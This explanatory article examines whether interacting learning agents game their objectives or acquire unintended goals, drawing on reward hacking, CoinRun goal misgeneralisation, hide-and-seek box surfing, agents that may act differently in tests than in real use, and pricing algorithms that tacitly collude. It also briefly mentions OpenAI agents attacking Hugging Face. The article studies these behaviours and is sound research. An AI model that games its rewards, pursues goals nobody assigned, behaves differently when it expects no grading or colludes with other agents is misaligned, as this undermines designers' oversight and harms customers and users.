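# Interacting Algorithms That Reinterpret Their Assigned Tasks

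## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A learning algorithm is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many such programs now work as agents, which observe their surroundings and choose actions over many steps. Increasingly, those surroundings contain other agents. Pricing programs react to rivals' pricing programs, and companies assign groups of language-model agents (large language models with tools such as a computer terminal) to a single job. People who worry about these systems often claim that interacting learning algorithms may learn the rules of their surroundings, pursue their assigned objectives in ways nobody intended, and come to serve goals their programmers never specified.

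That claim contains three separate claims, and each can be true while the others are false. The *learning claim* is that agents learn how their surroundings work, including the other agents in them. The *means claim* is that agents reach an assigned objective in a way their designers did not want. The assigned objective is what the designers told or rewarded the agent to do, while the intended task is what they wanted done, including limits they never wrote down. The *goal claim* is that agents end up serving a goal that nobody assigned.

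The goal claim is the alarming one, and writers often mistakenly support it with evidence for the means claim. A program that finds a loophole in its scoring rule is still doing what the rule rewards, and its designers can rewrite the rule. A program that has acquired a different goal may keep pursuing it after the rewrite. The difference has mattered in practice since July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

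### Machines that take instructions literally

The means claim has a long history. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines. His evidence came from checkers programs that recorded past games and used them to adjust the weight they gave to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

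Wiener worried that such machines act faster than people can follow and carry out a purpose to the letter. A bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants. Wiener wrote that we had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is ...".

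In both cases, the machine serves exactly the purpose somebody gave it; the factory, for example, makes bottles. Wiener therefore argued for the learning claim and the means claim, but touched on the goal claim only by remarking that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supported that remark with an analogy to clever Greek slaves in Roman households, but did not explain how a machine would acquire a purpose of its own.

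### Other agents as part of the environment

To say what agents learn about one another, one needs a model of agents that share a world. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training most relevant here, gives an agent a reward, a number that marks behaviour as better or worse, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions. The standard mathematics covers a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Michael Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out in 1994 that this picture leaves no room for a second learner. Other agents can appear in it only as part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. He proposed that researchers use the Markov game instead, which has five ingredients:

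- a set of states $S$, each describing the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
- a reward function $R_i$ for each agent;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

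Each agent tries to maximise its expected discounted reward, the average value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward it receives $t$ steps from now. Littman worked only on games between two agents with directly opposed rewards, but most cases that matter for the claim are general-sum games, in which the agents' interests may conflict at some points and coincide at others. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this broader class, in which each agent has its own reward that depends on what all the agents do, and uses a fixed number of steps in place of the discount factor.

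Now take the point of view of one agent. It chooses its own action and sees what happens next, without choosing what the others do. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), writes the transition rule that agent $i$ effectively faces as

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $j$ picks action $a_j$ in state $s$. The formula averages what would follow from every combination of moves the others might make, weighting each result by how likely they are to make those moves. The other agents' policies are therefore part of the rules agent $i$ faces. When those agents learn, their policies change, and so do these rules, even if the physical environment stays the same.

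In Littman's own experiment, much of what a player learned about soccer applied only to the weak opponent it trained against. He built a simple soccer game on a grid of 20 squares and used a standard single-agent method to train the player for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. The player won 99.4% of its games against that opponent but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. Littman then stopped the player's learning and trained a challenger to beat it, and the player won none of 5,500 games against the challenger.

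So the weak form of the learning claim needs little further support. Any competent learner in a shared environment will pick up regularities that are in fact other agents' habits, and it can do so without representing those agents as agents. A stronger version, that agents work out who else is present and what they are trying to do, needs separate evidence.

### Loopholes and learned goals

The means claim corresponds to specification gaming, which AI laboratories usually call reward hacking. In specification gaming, an agent meets its assigned objective in a way that defeats the intended task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a well-known case in which human supervisors rewarded a policy for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the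 supervisors. The fault lies in the reward, which depended on the appearance of a grasp.

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is faultless. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This happens because the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the goal the designers intended. The difference shows only when the agent enters a maze where, for example, the doors are blue and other objects are red.

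*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one negative reward after another, although it could observe those rewards. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure was a loss of ability, so it is not evidence about the agent's goal.

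Shah and colleagues draw a standard from cases like this. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if, in the new setting, the agent still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. An agent has the capabilities if, roughly, a little extra tuning would make it perform well. Its behaviour fits a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. The standard does not require the agent to have a desire, or even an internal representation of the goal.

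Hubinger and colleagues separate what training optimises a system *for* from what the system itself optimises, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer selected it for that purpose, but nothing inside the cap searches for ways to keep water in. A trained network might contain such a search, and would then have a criterion of its own, which they call the mesa-objective, after the Greek for "below". Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that scored well. The strongest form of the goal claim is that a system has a mesa-objective. They use "outer alignment" for matching the training objective to what people want, and "inner alignment" for matching the mesa-objective to the training objective. In 2019, they deliberately argued from general considerations rather than from trained systems,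 and thought that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous versions of the problem.

Behaviour alone reveals little about which goal an agent is pursuing. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and reward depends on the lamp. An agent that pursues light and an agent that pursues button presses will behave identically. An observer can tell them apart only by breaking the link between the button and the lamp.

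Two more kinds of behaviour can be mistaken for a new goal. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well because that collects dust, until it finds a richer source in the soil of a potted plant. Similarly, an agent that takes a password halfway through a task may not have a new goal, because passwords help with many tasks. Some writers argue that most goals favour gaining power, but taking a password is compatible with an ordinary assigned objective.

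Reward-seeking means trying to score well with whatever grades the behaviour, even when that conflicts with what users or developers want. Specification gaming can be a narrow habit of exploiting one faulty grader, whereas a reward-seeking agent looks for whatever the next grader rewards. Reward-seeking fits the three-way split awkwardly because nobody assigned "score well with the grader" as a goal, yet training rewarded exactly that. It belongs under the goal claim only if the agent adapts to new graders in situations where users clearly want something else.

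An agent needs some situational awareness to adjust to a grader, which is usable knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how it will be judged. Ngo and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour, and they distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical sense. It includes evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Because situational awareness is knowledge, it doesn't favour any goal by itself, but it makes every other diagnosis harder. An agent that has it could choose to exploit a loophole only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

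These ideas earn their keep by predicting different things:

| What is going on | If the reward changes | If the setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | With further training, the trick fades or a new loophole replaces it | The trick persists where it still scores, and the agent scores by other means where it does not |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent carries on at a loss until further training corrects it | The wrong goal shows only where it parts from the intended one |
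| Reward-seeking | On learning of a new grader, the agent switches to what that grader pays for, without retraining | Behaviour may slip where the agent expects no grading |
| Instrumental goal | The behaviour stops if it no longer helps with the main objective | The behaviour stops if an easier route to the main objective opens up |
| Situational awareness | The agent can recognise the change from clues | Behaviour can differ between tests and real use, if some goal gives a reason for it |

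The middle column should be read with care. Hubinger and colleagues note that an agent's actions no longer depend on the training reward once training ends. Changing the reward after that tests nothing unless the agent trains further or can find out about the change. If a trick becomes less common when punished, that does not prove the problem is fixed, because Ngo and colleagues warn that penalties for visible misbehaviour may teach subtler misbehaviour. The rows can also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal badly and the agent may then generalise badly from it as well.

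### Two robots and one parcel

In an invented example, a company wants parcels delivered, so it runs two warehouse robots, A and B, and gives each robot one point for every parcel it scans. A robot earns nothing for scanning the same parcel twice in a row, but it can earn another point for that parcel once the other robot has scanned it. Working alone, each robot delivers 10 parcels a day and earns 10 points. Working together, they learn to stand in an aisle and pass one parcel back and forth, which earns each of them 20 points a day but delivers no parcels.

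We can treat this as a Markov game in which each step is a day and each robot either delivers or passes. If both deliver, each earns 10 points. If both pass, each earns 20. If one delivers while the other tries to pass, the one that delivers earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If B passes with probability $p$, A's expected score is $20p$ for passing and 10 for delivering, so passing is better for A when $p$ is above one half. From A's side, B's policy $p$ is a fact about the warehouse, namely how often a parcel handed over comes back.

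Whether A gains by waiting for B also depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivering forever is worth $10/(1-0.9) = 100$ points and mutual passing forever is worth 200. If B joins in only after A has spent some days holding out a parcel without success, A still does better than by delivering if the wait is at most six days, since $200 \times 0.9^6$ is about 106 and $200 \times 0.9^7$ is about 96.

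The example supports the learning claim, because each robot's behaviour depends on a regularity in the other's. It also supports the means claim, because the robots collect scans in a way that defeats the purpose of a warehouse. It does not support the goal claim, because the company rewarded scans and the robots collect scans. The points they earn can explain why they hand a box to each other all day, though an observer might conclude that they had stopped working for the company and started working for themselves.

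Suppose that throughout training both robots could read a display of how many points each kind of scan currently earns, and that they learned to respond to it. To test whether their goal has changed, the company stops all further training and sets the display so that handovers earn nothing and deliveries still earn one point. If the robots go back to delivering, they were after points. If they keep passing the parcel, the company should block the aisle to see whether they move elsewhere and resume or merely repeat the old movements against the obstacle. It should also check that a little tuning still gets them to deliver. Robots that pass all of these checks meet the standard of Shah and colleagues, because they can do the intended task, do not do it, and competently do something else.

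That would be good evidence for the goal claim, though it would not show what happens inside the robots. Passing parcels for its own sake would look the same as passing them to stay near the other robot until someone separated the two, as with the button and the lamp.

### What a group adds

Without B, A goes back to earning 10. The exploit works only with both robots, so testing each one alone would not reveal it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will interact in use. It sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals and the behavior their designers intended. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude by cooperating where the designers wanted them to compete.

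Many of these failures involve no new goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. Each model did what it was trained to do, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make things worse among other systems that adapt to it. In its hypothetical example, rival booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations, the restaurants' software responds by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables. A bad collective outcome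 is therefore weak evidence that any agent's goal has changed.

Hammond and colleagues do allow for a more radical possibility, emergent agency, in which a group might have a goal that none of its members has. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict its behavior. The goal of building a mound predicts a termite colony's behavior very well, even though a single termite doesn't appear to have that goal. In their hypothetical case, moderation bots on a social network each only raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together they shift users' political views.

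This standard is much easier to meet than the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require, and a group could meet it without containing anything like a plan. The warehouse pair does not meet it, because treating the robots as two separate point-collectors already explains everything they do. The pair would begin to look like an agent if the exchange continued even though each robot lost points by it. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and emergent agency is the only one of their failure modes and risk factors without a case study.

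### Five questions for any case

Real cases rarely arrive as neatly as the warehouse. Five questions help to keep the three claims apart.

1. **What did the designers intend?** The best evidence dates from before anything went wrong, since it is easy to discover afterwards that one had always meant to forbid something.
2. **What did they actually assign or reward?** This calls for the instructions or the scoring rule itself. A gap between this answer and the intended task leaves room for specification gaming.
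3. **What did the agents learn about their surroundings?** Replacing one of the agents, as Littman did, shows how much of the learning concerned that agent in particular.
4. **What goal did the behaviour serve?** It may be the assigned objective, a step towards it, the approval of a grader or something else. Only a situation in which these come apart can decide between them.
5. **What did the presence of other agents add?** The comparison to make is with the same agent alone, under the same reward. If the lone agent behaves in the same way, the others may have added nothing.

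## Game-playing agents that exploited a simulator or learned the wrong goal

Much of the early evidence on the means claim and the goal claim comes from two experiments with simple game worlds. In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents found ways to win that the designers had not foreseen. In 2021, another group trained an agent to fetch a coin, but it learned to do something else. Both results surprised the researchers, but only the coin experiment is evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal.

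### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it in place so that only its own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if every hider was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

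The agents learned by self-play, so their opponents improved along with them. All agents on both sides shared one set of learned parameters, but each acted only on its own observations.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to make forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Chasing no longer worked against a closed fort, so the seekers had a reason to learn a way over the wall. About 75 million games later, they were dragging ramps to the forts and jumping in. This made loose ramps a danger to the hiders, and within another 10 million games they were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building their forts.

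Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this defence to 458 million games. It only partly worked, because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

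Box surfing, as the researchers called it, was possible because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, and the simulator allowed this whether or not the agent was on the ground. An agent could therefore stand on a box, grab it, and push itself along with the box. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because there is nothing outside the crate to push against. OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

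In a variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The designers froze the seekers during a preparation phase to give the hiders a head start. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the phase to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which required no odd physics.

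### What competition added, and what it left alone

A hider with no seeker in the arena is never seen, so it would get the full reward by standing still and have almost nothing to learn. Agents have a reason to build forts only because there are seekers, and to move ramps only because there are forts. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without the game, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose, and moved them less when the reward included more details of the arena. They had a different reward as well as no opponents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

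The claim that interacting agents will discover unintended strategies should be qualified, because these agents needed a varied world and an enormous amount of practice as well as competition. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number, shape and starting positions of the objects, the agents went through only two of the six stages. Agents trained on small batches of experience never got as far as locking away the ramps.

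The assigned objective never changed. The seekers rode boxes because this brought hiders into view, and they were rewarded for seeing hiders. This counts as specification gaming if the intended task was to find hiders in a world with believable physics, a rule nobody had written down, but not if the task was simply to find them. Baker and colleagues take the first view, listing box surfing among the agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", along with hiders that fled the play area behind boxes. They call for ways to build environments without such behaviour.

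Further experiments with food suggest that the hiders' tactics depended on the rewards. Hiders that could earn extra points by eating while hidden learned to build their forts around the food. When the food could reappear anywhere in a wider area, they ignored it and built small forts to protect themselves. Each variant involved new training, so these results do not show what an already trained hider would do if its rewards changed. The researchers also did not report disabling the physics quirk to see what trained seekers would do. Still, the original reward explains all six stages without a second goal.

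### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing whether agents can cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always in the same place, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level.

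The success rate can mislead because the coin often lies in the path of an agent heading elsewhere. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it went past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. These rates are not comparable with those in the original experiment, which used a different baseline.

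Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check in their own replication by making the coin invisible. The agent's average score hardly changed, so the coin was not guiding it.

Knowing that the agent ignored the coin doesn't settle what it was pursuing. The original researchers tested whether it was moving right or trying to reach the end wall by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports moving right. Its training system also contained a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the component that chose actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, a difference that is lost when people speak of "the agent's goal".

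### Why this is a wrong goal and not a loophole

The simplest way to tell a loophole from a wrong goal is to check whether the behavior raised the agent's score. Box surfing was a loophole because it gained the seekers points. The CoinRun agent passed up the only points in the game, which indicates that it had learned the wrong goal.

The remedies also differ. OpenAI could have stopped box surfing by changing how forces work in the simulator. In CoinRun, the problem was in the training levels, where going right always led to the coin. The rules needed no repair, because the coin gave the same reward wherever it was. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere.

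A sceptic could reply that "go right and dodge things" is a habit, and that calling it a goal makes too much of it. The original paper has a formal answer, which compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum models the policy as pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second models it as a device that follows a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to observations. The weights $\eta$ give each candidate's prior plausibility. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the test and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$.

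The researchers calculated these quantities only for a small grid world, using paths they generated for the purpose. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered. For CoinRun, the conclusion rests on judgement. I would put more weight on their maze experiment, where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Since every maze was different, no fixed sequence of moves would have taken it there.

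 Even so, the paper does not claim to have found an internal search of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

Another of its experiments shows how a useful step can turn into a goal. An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. During training, collecting keys would have looked like just a way to open chests, and only the change in proportions showed that the agent had learned to value the keys themselves.

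Agents trained in the same way can learn different wrong goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* describes more than 1,000 agents that had to choose between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. Their preference could change when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. An agent's preferences can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek particular objects in mazes and offered them 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from a first round of training also survived a second round with a different target, so training an agent on a new task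 may not remove an old goal.

None of this required a second learner. The monsters in CoinRun are just part of the environment, and the agent would have learned to go right without them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition can even help to prevent wrong goals. Suppose that the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, and that scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always follows the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent can still be following the wrong goal when training ends.

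Their remedy is an adversary that chooses training levels to maximise the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best score possible on that level. If a mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can increase regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. In their experiments, this made wrong goals less common but did not eliminate them. The method also depends on the reward being right in the unusual levels the adversary picks, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

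### What the agents knew about their surroundings

Neither experiment shows any sign that the agents were aware of their wider context. The hide-and-seek agents received the positions, velocities and sizes of things in view, distance readings, each agent's team and the time left to prepare. From these they learned that locked boxes stay put and that a box will carry a rider. Nothing they received described designers, a test or a difference between intended physics and a bug, so a seeker had no basis for treating box riding as less normal than walking.

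The CoinRun agent had even less information. It saw one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier frames. A coin in the middle of a level was a visible clue that something had changed, but it barely affected the agent's behaviour.

Baker and colleagues also tested how far their agents' knowledge carried over to new tasks. Agents with hide-and-seek experience did somewhat better than agents without it on three of five tasks. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than an untrained network and ended up no better, despite their practice at building forts. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

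### Later evidence from language models

Language models have since shown similar failures. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples in which a model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples all fit the rule "always ask something first", much as the CoinRun levels fit "go right".

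Other cases are harder to classify, because researchers often don't know exactly what the training rewarded. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when the information is harmful. But during training, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice. If so, the fault was in the reward, and this is not a case of learning the wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, similarly warns that feedback may reward answers that look correct over work that is correct.

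The larger change is that a language model can respond to the kind of situation it is in. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small model that could answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels. Training had selected Alice, and her refusals on B were never penalised because training included no B questions.

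The researchers planted both characters, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it arises naturally. Refusing is also a minimal goal. The same pattern appeared in a more informative version, in which the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one. A model can do this reliably only if it can work out the correct answer. The labels stand in for the cues that more capable models use to tell tests from real use. Moving the coin was enough to expose the wrong goal in CoinRun, but an equivalent test of a language model could miss the problem if the model recognises it as a test.

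## Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Sellers in the same market compete for customers, but they would all earn more if nobody cut prices. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, one team can gain only what the other loses. When rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion mostly falls outside it, however much it costs customers.

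In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put simple learning algorithms into a simulated market and rewarded each one for its own profit. The algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Economists still disagree about whether such algorithms learn to collude or only fail to learn to compete.

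### Q-learning

The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The table has a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best action from then on. The entries start out as rough guesses. After each action, the algorithm observes its reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, and revises a single entry:

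$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q_t(s_{t+1},a)\right]$$

The fresh estimate in the bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next row. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the fresh estimate. Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, an entry stands at 6.00, the algorithm earns 0.32, and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. The fresh estimate is $0.32 + 0.95 \times 6.20 = 6.21$, so the entry rises to $0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times 6.21$, or about 6.03. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one entry.

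An algorithm that always picked the price with the highest entry might miss a price that earned more, so it also has to explore. In period $t$, it picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, $\beta$ was $4 \times 10^{-6}$, so the algorithms chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods but only about 2% after a million.

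Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy under certain conditions when a single algorithm learns in a world with fixed rules. The guarantee doesn't hold when two algorithms learn at once, because each one's changing prices alter the rules the other faces.

### The pricing game

In the baseline market, two firms each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make. Both set their prices at the same moment in every period. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm $i$ sells

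$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy neither product, and the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch when prices differ. The firm's profit for the period, $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$, is its algorithm's reward.

If the firms competed only once and each set its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. Economists call this competitive benchmark the Bertrand-Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93.

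Each algorithm chose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state consisted of the two prices from the previous period, so its table had $15 \times 15 = 225$ rows and 3,375 entries. This memory matters because an algorithm can respond to a rival's price cut only if the cut appears in its state. The algorithms had no prior information about demand or about each other, and the rival's last price served only as half of a row's label.

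A pair played until neither algorithm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. For middling values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this took 850,000 periods on average. The researchers then measured how much of the possible extra profit the firms had captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

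This profit gain is 0 if the firms earn only the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the baseline market, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel calculate in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), each firm earns 0.2229 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. When both algorithms settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. At that price, each firm sells 0.414 units and earns $0.78 \times 0.414 = 0.323$, so

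$$\Delta = \frac{0.323 - 0.2229}{0.3375 - 0.2229} \approx 0.87$$

A price two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level brings in 87% of the extra profit that the monopoly price would, because profit changes little near its peak.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and found average profit gains between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, the average was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It also fell below 60% when a firm entered and left the market at random.

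### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues use economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. Without such a scheme, an algorithm that charges a high price may simply be missing a chance to earn more by undercutting its rival.

To test whether the algorithms punished undercutting, the researchers took pairs that had settled on their prices and forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first algorithm returned to its own strategy in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. Undercutting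 reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Other results also suggested that the threat of punishment kept prices high. An algorithm without memory cannot punish, and when the researchers removed the memory, only modest profit gains remained. Punishment also cannot deter an algorithm whose reward gives little weight to future profits. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Even 16% overstates how far the algorithms had learned to keep prices high, because rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price can alone produce a gain of up to 12%.

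After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the cut price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argued that this overshooting makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain in a system that mechanically drifts back to its resting point. They also found that in about half of the sessions, each algorithm's strategy was the best response to the other's at the prices the pair actually charged. The average loss from falling short of the best response was only 0.2%.

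### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They did not know which stations had adopted the software, or when, so they looked for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in features of a station's pricing that point to the use of an algorithm. Most of the breaks they found came around the time the software spread.

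Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its local market is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument. A headquarters decision to adopt makes a station more likely to adopt, but is less likely to depend on that station's local market. If margins rise where headquarters pushed adoption, local conditions are a less plausible explanation.

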